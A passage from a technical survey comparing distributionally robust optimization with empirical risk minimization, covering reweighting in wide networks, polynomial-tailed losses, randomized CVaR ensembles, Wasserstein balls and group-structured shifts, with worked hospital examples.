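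The zero initialization limits how far the theorem applies to ordinary networks. When the output weights are zero, a small change to any earlier layer leaves the output unchanged, so the linearized model trains only the output layer on top of fixed random features, whereas practical networks learn their features. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that results for very wide networks may not carry over to general ones.

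### Classification and the direction of the parameters

The logistic loss never reaches zero at finite parameters, so when a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent makes the parameters grow without limit. Only their direction affects the predicted labels. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions on the inputs, weights and learning rate, this direction converges to the max-margin classifier (Theorems 7 and 8). This classifier depends only on the data and maximizes the smallest margin on the training examples among all parameter vectors of length 1.

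In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) credit the result for fixed weights to Xu, Ye and Ruan and explain it by treating weights as copies. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copying an example does not change the smallest margin. Another explanation is that, for a large margin m, the logistic loss is close to exp(−m), and a weight w turns this into exp(−(m − log w)). The weight thus shifts the margin by a constant, which matters less as the margins grow.

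This convergence is very slow. Take two examples with unit-length inputs at right angles, exponential loss and weights of 1 and 100. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, their margins after time t are log(1 + t) and log(1 + 100t). At t = 100 the margins are 4.6 and 9.2, a ratio of 2. The ratio is 1.33 at t = 10^6 and still 1.17 at t = 10^12. More generally, according to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), the gap to the best margin closes at a rate of 1/log t. The weights may therefore still affect a model trained for a realistic number of steps.

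Zhai and colleagues could not reach the limit on the six images either. They trained with the logistic loss for 10 million epochs, until the ERM loss became so small that the computer rounded it to zero and training stopped. The directions found by importance weighting and group DRO were still about 0.06 from the ERM direction. This is compatible with the theorem but does not show that the gap closes.

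### Regularization works by spoiling the fit

A common remedy is to add a penalty (μ/2)·‖θ − θ(0)‖² that keeps the parameters near their starting point. The best parameters then depend on the weights. Suppose the training inputs are orthogonal and have length 1. A linear model trained from zero with the squared loss and this penalty fits a fraction qᵢ/(qᵢ + μ) of each label. With weights of 0.1 and 0.5 and μ = 0.001, the fractions are 0.99 and 0.998, so the weights barely matter. With μ = 0.5, the fractions are 0.17 and 0.5, so the weights matter a lot, but the model fits neither example well.

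Zhai and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally for wide networks. With the squared loss, if the regularized model's training loss falls below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most the order of √ε (Theorem 6). With the logistic loss, they cannot prove a result without a penalty, because the growing parameters break the linear approximation. With a penalty, a network whose training loss is below ε predicts the same label as the max-margin linearized network wherever the linearized network's score exceeds a threshold that falls as ε shrinks (Theorem 9). In the six-image experiment, the three methods reached the same solution with almost no training loss at μ = 0.1, but at μ = 10 they reached different solutions and the training loss stayed well above zero.

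The regularization result may fail for networks that learn features. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) shows that in this regime, ridge penalties select solutions that fit the data but differ systematically from those gradient descent reaches without a penalty. The paper does not study reweighting, so it leaves open whether a small penalty would let the example weights affect the solution.

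### Losses with polynomial tails

Wang and colleagues reply that the problem is the exponential tail of the loss, not the size of the model. They keep a conventional loss up to some margin β and replace the rest with a power, 1/(m − β + 1)^c, which falls much more slowly. For a linear model on separable data, gradient descent then converges to the direction that minimizes

Σ wᵢ / (θ·zᵢ)^c, where zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ,

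among the unit vectors that classify every example correctly (Proposition 4.1). The weights remain in this formula, and a heavier example gets a larger margin.

In the two-example case with the loss 1/m, the margin m grows at the rate w/m², so m³ is proportional to w. The ratio of the margins therefore approaches the cube root of 100, about 4.6. The weight scales the margin under this loss, whereas it only shifts the margin under the exponential loss.

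The cube root also explains why Wang and colleagues recommend weighting minority examples by about τ³, rather than the usual τ, when the majority has τ times as many training examples. They study two high-dimensional clusters, one per label, with a balanced test set. They prove that this weight gives a test error that goes to zero in settings where the max-margin classifier's error stays at 12.5% or more. In high dimensions the examples are nearly at right angles to each other, so each one contributes to the classifier in proportion to its margin. For the minority examples to balance the majority, each must have τ times the margin, which takes a weight of τ³.

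Their experiments on real networks support the reply, though the theory does not cover these networks. Without regularization, they trained networks past the point of 100% training accuracy on a cat-and-dog task with ten times as many cats as dogs and on a small sample of celebrity photographs with four unequal groups. The reweighted polynomial loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy. For the weights, they used exponents of 1.5 and 2, the largest that kept training stable, instead of 3. On the six MNIST images, Zhai and colleagues found that the same kind of loss left the reweighted directions more than 0.22 away from ERM's, and the gap was still growing.

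Other methods change the margins directly. Adding a constant to a class's score during training acts like a weight and has no effect in the limit, but Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, show that requiring a larger margin for rare classes does change the solution, as does adjusting the scores after training. Neither of these two methods is always better in their model. Dividing each class's scores by its own temperature fails badly on some problems, and with two classes it does not change the classifier. Tuning also made a large difference in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A competing loss reached 58.6% accuracy on the cat-and-dog task with its published settings, then gained about 10 points after a wider search and beat their loss by 2 points.

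### Early stopping and networks that learn features

The theorems concern training that runs for an unlimited time. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyzes earlier stages of training in a model outside the wide-network limit. It replaces the network's features with freely trainable vectors, so that the model is a product of two matrices, and uses the squared loss. With or without weights, training ends with the same outputs, but the order of learning differs. Without weights, the model first learns to tell the common classes apart, then to separate common from rare classes, and last to tell the rare classes apart. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the delay between the first and last steps is √R − 1 times as long as the first step takes. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency, this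 ratio is never more than about 0.41. For R = 10, the ratio is 2.16 without weights and 0.13 with them.

They saw the same order in a small convolutional network trained on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned the three distinctions by about steps 40, 150 and 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all the classes by step 70. Wang and colleagues also found that stopping early improved the accuracy of reweighted networks under both kinds of loss. Zhai and colleagues are less optimistic, and cite large benchmark studies in which robust methods did not significantly improve on ERM even with early stopping.

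It is unclear whether reweighting improves the features a network learns. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses two-layer networks trained on fresh data at each step and predicts that balancing the groups would slow the learning of a misleading shortcut. But *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?* (2024) finds that equal weights give the best features in a symmetric toy model with several classes. For regression with two-layer ReLU networks, *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) describes the implicit bias as largely unknown even without weights, so there is no general result yet to compare reweighted training against.

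The optimizer can also change which classifier training converges to. On separable data, Adam converges to either the usual max-margin direction or one that maximizes a different kind of margin, depending on a small constant in its update rule. Copying an example changes neither margin, so the argument from copies suggests that fixed weights would not matter for Adam either.

Many practitioners avoid the problem by keeping a trained network's features and retraining only its last layer on new data, where there are often fewer parameters than examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights do work in this setting but must be larger than usual. Let κ be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, π the share of the minority class and r the ratio of majority to minority examples. For the squared loss and two Gaussian clusters,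 the minority weight that equalizes the two error rates is

r + (r − 1)·κ/(2π − κ).

With a 20% minority, the usual weight is r = 4. The formula gives a weight of 7 at κ = 0.2, 13 at κ = 0.3 and 121 at κ = 0.39. At κ = 0.4 and above, no finite weight equalizes the error rates. In their tests on celebrity photographs, the best weight for the minority class also grew as the number of retraining images fell.

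## Constructed cases in which the robust classifier differs

When a model cannot fit every example, the example weights affect the result again, but DRO and ERM still rank classifiers the same way by misclassification rate. This holds only if every mistake has the same loss, the classifier gives each input one fixed label, and every shift is a reweighting of the training data. If any of these conditions fails, DRO and ERM can select different classifiers, even when each example has its own weight and the ball involves no groups.

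### Mistakes with unequal costs

Suppose a missed pneumonia costs the hospital group 10 and a false alarm costs 1. Classifier C raises a false alarm for 11% of patients and misses no cases. Classifier D misses pneumonia in 1% of patients and raises no false alarms. The average cost is 0.11 for C and 0.10 for D, so ERM on the cost picks D.

The Pearson formula for the 0-1 loss, the average plus √δ times the standard deviation, also holds for this loss as long as no weight has to be negative. The standard deviation is √(0.11 × 0.89) = 0.313 for C and 10 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.995 for D. With δ = 0.5, the worst-case costs are

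C: 0.11 + 0.707 × 0.313 = 0.33

D: 0.10 + 0.707 × 0.995 = 0.80.

DRO therefore picks C, and it does so at any Pearson radius above about 0.0002.

The worst case makes C's mistakes about three times as common and D's about eight times as common, because a ball of a given radius allows the probability of a rare event to grow by a larger factor. Under the 0-1 loss this cannot change the ranking, and D's error rate rises only to 8% while C's rises to 33%. If each of D's mistakes has a loss of 10 instead of 1, D's worst-case loss is 0.8 and C's is 0.33, so the ranking reverses. The earlier proof fails here because two classifiers whose losses take the values 0, 1 and 10 can have the same average loss but very different tails.

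The choice of ball now affects which classifier wins, as it never did under the 0-1 loss.

| Objective | Cost of C | Cost of D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.11 | 0.10 | D |
| Pearson, δ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | C |
| Kullback-Leibler, δ = 0.5 | 0.51 | 2.22 | C |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.20 | D |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.00 | C |

CVaR agrees with ERM at α = 0.5 because the worst half of the data contains all the mistakes of either classifier. Every mistake then gets the maximum weight of 2, which doubles the average loss of both classifiers. D has the higher CVaR only when α falls below 0.1.

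Whether C is the better choice depends on which mistakes become more common. In the distribution that is worst for C, false alarms triple, and C has a loss of 0.33 while D has a loss of about 0.08. In the distribution that is worst for D, C has a loss of about 0.10 and D has a loss of 0.80. DRO picks C because its worst-case loss is lower, even if the group has no reason to expect more missed cases.

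Other losses with more than two values behave the same way. Suppose a classifier may refer an image to a radiologist, with a loss of 0.3 for a referral and 1 for a mistake. One classifier always answers and errs on 10% of images, for an average loss of 0.10. Another refers 30% of images and errs on 2%, for an average loss of 0.11. ERM picks the first, but with the same Pearson ball the worst-case average losses are 0.31 and 0.24, so DRO picks the second. Grading a disease on a scale also gives a loss with more than two values when larger errors have larger losses.

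### Choosing a model at random for each input

In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai and colleagues keep the 0-1 loss but let the classifier randomize. Their example has five models, each wrong on 10% of the inputs, and at most one is wrong on any input. The randomized classifier answers each input with one of the five models, chosen with equal probability.

The five models' mistakes cannot overlap, so together they cover half the examples. The randomized classifier is wrong with probability 0.2 on that half and never wrong on the other half, so its average error is still 10%. At α = 0.1, a single model's CVaR is 1, the maximum possible value, while the randomized classifier's is 0.2. At α = 0.5, both have a CVaR of 0.2.

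Proposition 2 of Zhai and colleagues shows that a randomized classifier never has a higher CVaR of the 0-1 loss than a deterministic one with the same average error rate p. The CVaR is at most 1 because no example's expected loss exceeds 1, and at most p/α because CVaR gives no example a weight above 1/α. A deterministic classifier's CVaR equals the smaller of these two limits.

The dual formula extends this result to every f-divergence ball. With the multipliers fixed, the worst-case risk is a constant plus the average of φ(L), where φ is convex and L is an example's expected loss. A convex function lies on or below the straight line between its end points, so

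φ(L) ≤ (1 − L)·φ(0) + L·φ(1).

The average of the right-hand side over the examples is the value for a deterministic classifier with the same error rate. The inequality still holds after minimizing over the multipliers, so the mixture's worst-case risk is never higher than that classifier's. In the five-model example, the worst-case error rate over a Pearson ball with δ = 0.5 is 31% for a single model and 17% for the mixture.

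This gain requires that the classifier draw a new model at random for each input and that the example weights not depend on the draw. If a hospital drew one of the five models on the first day and used it for every patient, that model would still have a CVaR of 1.

A majority vote does even better here, because at least four of the five models are right on every example and the vote is therefore always right. The vote is deterministic, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem compares classifiers within one model class, and the vote may not belong to the five models' class. Randomizing is more useful when most of the models fail on the same examples, because a vote is then wrong on all of them.

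### Building the mixture by boosting

Zhai and colleagues train such mixtures by boosting, a method that trains models one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. They adapt LPBoost, an older algorithm that chooses the weights by linear programming.

Given several trained models, one linear program finds the example weights that make the best model's weighted accuracy as low as possible, with each weight at most 1/α times the average. Its dual finds the probabilities of choosing each model that minimize the CVaR of the 0-1 loss. By Proposition 3, the two programs have the same value, which is 1 minus this minimum CVaR.

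In the five-model example, the worst weights are spread evenly over the half of the data where some model fails. Each model then has a weighted accuracy of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the algorithm can improve the mixture only by adding a model that does better than 0.8 under those weights. To find one, it repeatedly passes the worst weights to an ordinary training routine, called an unfair learner because it only tries to lower the weighted average loss.

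If the learner can always reach a weighted error of at most g, a regularized form of the linear program reduces the CVaR on the training data to at most g + 0.1 at α = 0.1 after about 7,400 models. This bound comes from earlier work on boosting and requires a separate set of models for each α.

Zhai and colleagues' other algorithm, α-AdaLPBoost, needs less computation and trains one set of models for all values of α. In each round, an example's weight is proportional to exp(η × its total loss so far), where η is a step size. A linear program on validation data then picks the mixing probabilities for the chosen α. The program can put all the probability on the first model or spread it evenly, so the mixture's CVaR on the validation data is never higher than that of either option. Zhai and colleagues show that an even mixture of T models has a CVaR of at most g + √(log n/(2T)) on n training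 examples. With 45,000 images and 100 models, the second term is 0.23, so the guarantee is loose at the sizes they use.

Their four datasets are COMPAS (predicting reoffending), CelebA (recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (classifying small images).

| Dataset | Network | Models in the mixture | Iterations per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | three-layer network | 100 | 500 |
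| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 50 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-1 | 100 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 50 | 10,000 |

Each run starts from a network trained by ERM for between 3 and 40 epochs, and every experiment uses five random seeds. The baselines are a single ERM network and the even mixture. The results are shown as curves of test CVaR against α, without a table of values. For small α, α-AdaLPBoost has a much lower CVaR than ERM and nearly matches the even mixture. For large α, the linear program gives almost all the probability to the first ERM model, and the curve nearly coincides with ERM's. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the average error of α-AdaLPBoost mostly lies between those of ERM and the even mixture, so its lower CVaR comes with some loss of accuracy relative to ERM. With 30 models, training takes three to six times as long as ERM.

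Part of this gain follows from arithmetic. A single network's CVaR is 1 whenever α is at or below its error rate, while a mixture can have a lower CVaR if its members do not all fail on the same examples. The experiments show how large the gap is for real networks, but they do not separate the effects of boosting and randomizing. A mixture of networks trained by ERM from different seeds would have tested this, and a majority vote would have tested whether randomizing was necessary. The COMPAS experiments also used the training set as the validation set because the dataset is small.

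If each network fits every training example, all the training losses are zero, so the boosting weights stay uniform and the later networks differ from the first only through continued training on random batches. Only the mixing probabilities, which come from validation data, can then change in response to mistakes.

### What a lower CVaR means for a real group

Lowering the CVaR lowers the upper bound on every large enough group's error rate, but not necessarily the error rate of any particular group. In the hospital example, suppose A and B make no mistakes in common, and a mixture uses each for half the patients.

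| | A | B | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| Worst-case error, Pearson, δ = 2.25 | 55% | 61% | 42% |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Error under the reversed site mix | 25% | 18% | 21.5% |
| Error at the worse site | 30% | 20% | 25% |

The mixture has a higher ordinary error than A but a much lower worst-case error, so DRO and ERM select different classifiers. B has the highest worst-case error and CVaR, but also the lowest error at its worse site and under the reversed mix. Under any fixed distribution, a mixture's error is the weighted average of its members' errors, so it can't be lower than that of its best member. The mixture's worst-case risk is lower only because A and B have different worst distributions.

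The mixture is therefore a hedge for a user who does not know which subpopulation will grow, but a user who knows it will be the rural patients should choose B. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that CVaR is a loose bound on worst-group error, and that the model with the lowest CVaR need not have the lowest worst-group error. They measure CVaR and average error, and leave worst-group error to future work. They also find that the ensembles improve tail performance by lowering accuracy for the majority.

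Another weakness of randomized decisions is that people can retry until they get the answer they want. In the paper's example, a credit-card applicant reapplies until the model approves the application. If each attempt has a 20% chance of a wrong approval, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of at least one. The lender could reuse the first draw for each applicant, but the rule would then give one fixed answer per person, and the theorem for deterministic classifiers would apply.

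### Regression, where training and test loss are the same

In regression, DRO and ERM can differ even without randomized answers. Suppose the hospital group predicts the same length of stay, c days, for every patient and uses squared error. The 80 city patients each stay 2 days and the 20 rural patients each stay 7.

ERM predicts the mean, 3 days. DRO with a Pearson radius of 2.25 predicts 4.5 days, which gives city and rural patients the same squared error, 6.25. For predictions below 4.5, the rural patients have the larger loss, and the worst distribution in the ball is the reversed site mix. For predictions above 4.5, the city patients have the larger loss, and the worst distribution contains only them.

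| Prediction | Loss on the training mix | Loss on the reversed mix |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, 3 days | 4.00 | 13.00 |
| DRO, 4.5 days | 6.25 | 6.25 |

DRO halves the loss under the reversed mix without knowing which patients are rural. DRO did not help in the classification example with the same radius because all mistakes had the same loss. Here the squared error is larger for one site than for the other, so weights that depend only on the loss also differ between the sites. The gain carries over to testing because the user measures squared error there too, as Hu and colleagues point out.

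Now suppose a clerk records one city patient's stay as 52 days instead of 2. The ERM prediction rises from 3 to 3.5 days. The DRO prediction rises from 4.5 to about 10.3 days, longer than any real stay, because the worst distribution gives the bad record about 16% of the probability. On the correct records under the reversed mix, these predictions have expected losses of about 23 for DRO and 10 for ERM. The outlier in the classification example affected DRO for the same reason.

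### Moving the inputs instead of reweighting them

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, keep the 0-1 loss and deterministic classifiers but use a Wasserstein ball, whose radius limits the average distance that probability mass may move. They let inputs move but keep labels fixed.

An example's distance to misclassification is how far its input must move before the classifier gets it wrong. It is zero for an example that the classifier already gets wrong. If the ball has radius ε and dᵢ is the distance for example i, with probability pᵢ, the worst-case error rate is the largest value of

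Σ vᵢ, subject to 0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ pᵢ and Σ dᵢ·vᵢ ≤ ε.

Here vᵢ is the amount of example i's probability that ends up on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Examples that are already misclassified use none of the budget, so they count in full. The budget goes first to the correctly classified examples closest to the boundary.

The proof for f-divergences does not apply because the worst-case error rate depends on where the examples lie. Two classifiers with the same ordinary error rate can therefore have different worst-case error rates.

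Suppose A's 90 correct images are all 0.1 from its boundary and B's 88 correct images are all 1 from its boundary. At ε = 0.01, the worst-case error rate is 0.10 + 0.01/0.1 = 20% for A and 0.12 + 0.01/1 = 13% for B, so DRO picks B, although B makes more mistakes on the training data. At ε = 0.001, the rates are 11% and 12.1%, so DRO picks A. The choice switches from A to B at ε ≈ 0.0022.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright describe the solution for small and large radii. Let γ* be the largest margin on correctly classified examples among the classifiers with the fewest training errors. If there are n equally weighted examples and ε is positive but below γ*/n, the robust classifier has the fewest errors and the margin γ* (Theorem 2.4). It is therefore an ERM solution for the 0-1 loss, and robustness only determines which of the tied classifiers is chosen. At such a radius, the budget is too small to move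 even one whole correctly classified example across that classifier's boundary. The threshold shrinks as n grows, so with large samples this result covers only tiny radii.

At larger radii, the robust classifiers are those that maximize the average distance to misclassification over the fraction ρ of examples that are closest to the boundary or already misclassified, where ρ is the optimal worst-case error rate (Theorem 2.6). This is CVaR applied to the distance instead of the loss. In the example with ε = 0.01, ρ is 0.13. B's 13 smallest distances are twelve zeros and a 1, which average 0.077, while A's 13 smallest average 0.023.

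For linear classifiers, they show that the problem is equivalent to minimizing ε times a norm of the coefficients plus the average ramp loss. The ramp loss is 1 for every misclassified example and falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to 1. A mislabelled point far on the wrong side therefore has no influence on the boundary, whereas under the exponential loss of Kullback-Leibler DRO its influence grows without limit. In their experiments, mislabelled points affected this method less than the hinge loss. The ramp loss is not convex, but standard descent methods appeared to find the global minimum, and they prove that no other stationary point exists for spherically symmetric distributions.

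Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess loss of ERM and Wasserstein DRO on a shifted distribution when the loss is Lipschitz. The part of the ERM bound due to the shift is the Lipschitz constant times the distance between the old and new distributions. For DRO, it is the same constant times the distance from the new distribution to the nearest distribution in the Wasserstein ball, plus a penalty that grows with the radius. These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for DRO does not prove that its loss is smaller. The analysis covers surrogate losses but not the error rate, because the 0-1 loss jumps at the decision boundary.

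A Wasserstein ball also suits small movements of the inputs, such as those a slightly different scanner could cause, better than it suits the hospital's reversed site mix. Reversing the mix requires moving 60% of the probability from city images to rural ones. If the labels are split the same way at both sites and the average distance between a city image and a rural one is 10, the ball needs a radius of about 6. At that radius, both A and B have a worst-case error rate of 100%, so the objective gives no basis for choosing between them.

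## Theory of structured shifts: which assumptions separate the two classifiers

In the hospital example, the reversed site mix had no effect on unstructured DRO's choice, because the ball also contained shifts that put more weight on individual misclassified examples. Hu and colleagues therefore propose a smaller set of shifts, in which the adversary can change only the proportions of user-defined groups. Robust training can then choose a different classifier from ordinary training, but not for every kind of group.

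### One weight per group

Suppose every training example belongs to one of S groups, and let z be its group. Hu and colleagues call z a latent category. The classifier need not see it, but the training data must record it. They assume

q(x, y | z) = p(x, y | z), while q(z) may differ from p(z).

For the hospital group, this means that the patients within each site stay the same and only the mix of sites changes. Write R_z(θ) for the expected loss within group z. The structured DRO problem is

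minimize over θ the maximum over w of Σ p(z) · w(z) · R_z(θ),

subject to w(z) ≥ 0, Σ p(z)·w(z) = 1 and Σ p(z)·f(w(z)) ≤ δ, where the sums run over the groups. This is the unstructured problem with one change, which is that all the examples in a group share a weight.

With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst weights are proportional to exp(R_z/γ), and a binary search finds the γ that uses up the radius. With Pearson's divergence they are

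w(z) = 1 + √δ · (R_z − R)/s,

where R is the ordinary risk and s is the standard deviation of the group risks, the square root of Σ p(z)·(R_z − R)². Putting these weights into the objective gives

structured worst-case risk = R + √δ · s.

Hu and colleagues call the second term the sensitivity. It is zero for a model that does equally well in every group and large for one that does very badly in a few. The formula is exact until δ is large enough to make one of the weights negative, and beyond that it is an upper bound.

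For the hospital group, s is 10% for classifier A and 4% for classifier B. At δ = 2.25 the formula gives 25% for A and 18% for B, which are their error rates under the reversed mix, so DRO picks B. DRO picks B at any radius above 1/9, because the ball then includes mixes with a rural share of more than a third.

The choice of divergence affects how much a single group's share of the data can grow. If the model does badly only on a group with 10% of the data, a radius of 0.5 lets that share rise to 31% with Pearson's divergence and to about 50% with Kullback-Leibler. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing between them according to how concentrated a shift the user expects.

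### Two classifiers that change places

In this example, two groups contain 90% and 10% of the data. Classifier E mislabels every point in the smaller group and none in the larger, while classifier F mislabels 12% of each group. The table uses Pearson's divergence with δ = 0.5.

| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the large group | 0% | 12% |
| Error in the small group | 100% | 12% |
| Training error | 10% | 12% |
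| Unstructured worst-case error | 31.2% | 35.0% |
| Structured worst-case error | 31.2% | 12.0% |

ERM and unstructured DRO both pick E, and structured DRO picks F. The variance of the 0-1 loss shows why. It splits into a part between groups and a part within them:

R(1 − R) = s² + Σ p(z) · R_z · (1 − R_z).

The unstructured worst case depends on the total variance, which the error rate determines, whereas the structured worst case depends only on s, which can differ between classifiers with the same error rate. E misclassifies exactly the small group, so all of its variance lies between the groups, and the adversary loses nothing by having to give every point in a group the same weight. F's variance lies entirely within the groups, where the adversary can no longer use it.

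The proof of Theorem 1 fails for structured sets because its averaging step would put different weights on two examples in the same group. Theorem 3 has a similar problem, since its steeper loss depends on the worst-case weight being a function of the loss, but with groups, two examples with the same loss can have different weights.

Sharing weights also limits the influence of outliers. In the earlier example with one positive at x = −5, unstructured Kullback-Leibler DRO gave the outlier a weight of 6.24 and misclassified 11 of the 20 points. If each label is a group instead, the outlier shares its weight with nine ordinary positives. At the same radius of 0.41, its weight is 1.44, the fitted b is about 1.30, and only the outlier is misclassified. This limit would not apply to an outlier in a group of its own.

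The structured worst-case error also has a different ceiling, which is the error in the worst group. For classifier A, this is 30%, reached at a Pearson radius of 4. With a radius that large, structured DRO minimizes only the largest group loss.

Hu and colleagues also recommend the structured worst-case error for evaluating classifiers. Unlike the unstructured version, it can favour a less accurate model whose performance is more even across groups.

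### A shift in label proportions

The groups can be the labels. Suppose a single measurement x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of −1 for healthy patients and +1 for sick ones. In the training data, 90% of patients are sick. The classifier predicts "sick" when x is above some threshold.

ERM puts the threshold where the two labels are equally probable. The log-odds of "sick" are 2x + log 9, which is zero at x = −1.10. This threshold mislabels about 54% of the healthy patients and 2% of the sick ones, for an error rate of 7%. Unstructured DRO with the 0-1 loss chooses the same threshold at any radius below the ceiling.

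Structured DRO considers only changes in the share of healthy patients. With Pearson's divergence and δ = 0.5, that share can rise from 10% to 31%, and the best threshold for a 31% share is −0.40. Healthy patients still have the higher error rate at that threshold, so 31% is also its worst share, which makes −0.40 the robust solution. At a radius of 1.78 or more, or 0.51 or more with Kullback-Leibler, the ball includes an even split, and the solution is the minimax threshold of 0, where each label has an error rate of 16%.

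| Threshold | Error at 10% healthy | At 31% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.10 (ERM) | 7.0% | 18.1% | 27.9% | 48.7% |
| −0.40 (δ = 0.5) | 10.1% | 14.1% | 17.7% | 25.3% |
| 0 (minimax) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

In this example, no classifier, however complex, beats the best threshold under any of these mixes, so the gain does not depend on a poor model class. The gain does not depend on the 0-1 loss either. A change in label proportions adds a constant to the log-odds, so a logistic model that is well-specified under one mix is well-specified under all of them. Structured DRO with log loss therefore only moves the intercept, and it reaches the same thresholds.

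### When grouping the weights makes no difference

Some structures leave an unrestricted model exactly where ERM puts it. Suppose the shift changes only how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) stays fixed. The error rate under a shifted distribution q is

Σ q(x) · (probability that the prediction at x is wrong),

and the Bayes classifier minimizes the probability at every x. It therefore has the lowest error under every such q, and so the lowest worst-case error too. DRO may have other solutions, which differ on inputs that get no weight, but none of them does better in the worst case.

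The same argument applies to a surrogate loss. The scores that minimize the expected loss at each input do not depend on how common the input is, so the ERM predictor solves the robust problem. A true probability of 90% could be estimated as 75% with unstructured Kullback-Leibler DRO, but here it stays at 90%. The model class only has to be well-specified for ordinary training and need not contain every function.

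Groups can produce this kind of shift without the user intending it. With group weights w(z), the new label probabilities are

q(y|x) = p(y|x) · E[w(z) | x, y] / E[w(z) | x].

If the input determines the group, the two expectations are equal and reweighting the groups does not change p(y|x). For example, if the older rural scanner leaves a visible mark on every image, an unrestricted model can use the mark to treat the two sites differently, and reweighting the sites does not change its best prediction for any image. Structured shifts can separate DRO from ERM in an unrestricted class only if the group carries information about the label that the input does not.

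ERM and DRO can make the same prediction even when the best prediction changes within the ball. Suppose every patient has the same image, so the images show no sign of the site, and 30% of city patients and 70% of rural ones have pneumonia. Under the training mix the pneumonia rate is 38%, so ERM predicts "clear". Under the reversed mix, which is within the Pearson ball of radius 2.25, the rate is 62%, so the best prediction is "pneumonia". But DRO also predicts "clear", because its worst-case error is 62%, while that of "pneumonia" is 70%, reached under a mix with only city patients. If the rural rate were 90%, ERM would still predict "clear", but the worst-case errors would be 78% for "clear" and 70% for "pneumonia", so DRO would predict "pneumonia".

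The other way to separate the two methods is to restrict the model. Suppose a measurement x is uniform between 0 and 1 at both sites. City patients have pneumonia when x is above 0.4, and rural patients when it is above 0.8, because the old rural scanner reads high. If the model can use the site, both methods find the two thresholds and make no errors. Now suppose the model must use one threshold for everyone.

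| | City error | Rural error | Training error | Error under the reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, threshold 0.4 | 0% | 40% | 8% | 32% |
| Structured DRO, threshold 0.6 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The DRO row holds for any ball that lets the rural share rise above one half, such as the Pearson ball of radius 2.25. At a Pearson radius of 0.5, the rural share can reach only 48%, so DRO keeps the ERM threshold. When DRO does protect against the shift, training error rises from 8% to 20%. Letting the model use the site would remove the problem.

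Duchi and Namkoong's regression examples, in which a linear model fits each subpopulation but not the mixture, belong to the same restricted-model case. In networks that fit every training example, the group weights can lose their effect for different reasons, covered in "Theory of training dynamics: reweighting in networks that fit every example".

### What the user has to supply

Hu and colleagues have the user choose the grouping, based on knowledge of how the data might change, rather than inferring it from the data. The simplest choice is to group by label. A finer grouping uses sub-categories, such as influenza types A, B and C within the label "flu". Data can also be grouped by time or place of collection, on the reasoning that data from one situation will "share the same destiny" when the distribution shifts.

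A grouping unrelated to the errors does little harm. If every candidate classifier performs equally well in every group, s is zero and structured DRO reduces to ERM.

The structured worst-case error is falsely reassuring when the groups are too coarse. Classifier F's is 12%, so no change in the two group proportions can raise its error above that. But F's mistakes in the large group make up 10.8% of the data, and they may all come from one unrecorded kind of patient that F always misclassifies. If that kind of patient grew to 30% of the population, F's error would rise to about 31%.

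A very fine grouping brings back the original result, because the uncertainty set is unstructured again when every example is its own group. Even with a correct grouping, choosing F over E lowers accuracy on the old mix by two percentage points, which is a loss if the shift never comes.

The user also chooses δ. Hu and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to estimate the ordinary risk and the sensitivity separately, and raising δ until the loss of accuracy is no longer worth the reduction in sensitivity.

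Estimating the group proportions and group risks from N examples adds error. For scores that are linear in the parameters, Hu and colleagues prove that the fitted parameters approach the population solution at a rate of N^(−1/4) (Theorem 4), slower than the usual parametric rate of N^(−1/2). At this rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many examples instead of 4. They attribute the slowdown to the inner maximization and note that a proof for a specific f-divergence might recover the usual rate.

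Theorem 4 gives the same N^(−1/4) rate for the excess worst-case risk, but this seems loose. By Lemma 6, the set of allowed weights moves in proportion to the error in the estimated group proportions, which is of order N^(−1/2). The errors in the group risks are of the same order, so the excess risk should be too.

### Other ways to tie the weights together

Other proposals restrict the weights differently. Each reduces to ERM at one extreme, and most reduce to unstructured DRO at the other.

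| What the weight may depend on | Who supplies the structure | Same as ERM when | Same as unstructured DRO when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded group | The user, by grouping the data | There is one group | Every example is its own group |
| The input, with similar weights for nearby inputs | The user, through a distance and a smoothness limit | The weights cannot vary at all | The weights can vary without limit |
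| The label | The user, by assuming that nothing else shifts | The radius is zero | Never, if classes have several examples |
| The output of a trained model | Whoever designs that model | Its output is constant | It can produce any weights |

### Shifts in the inputs alone

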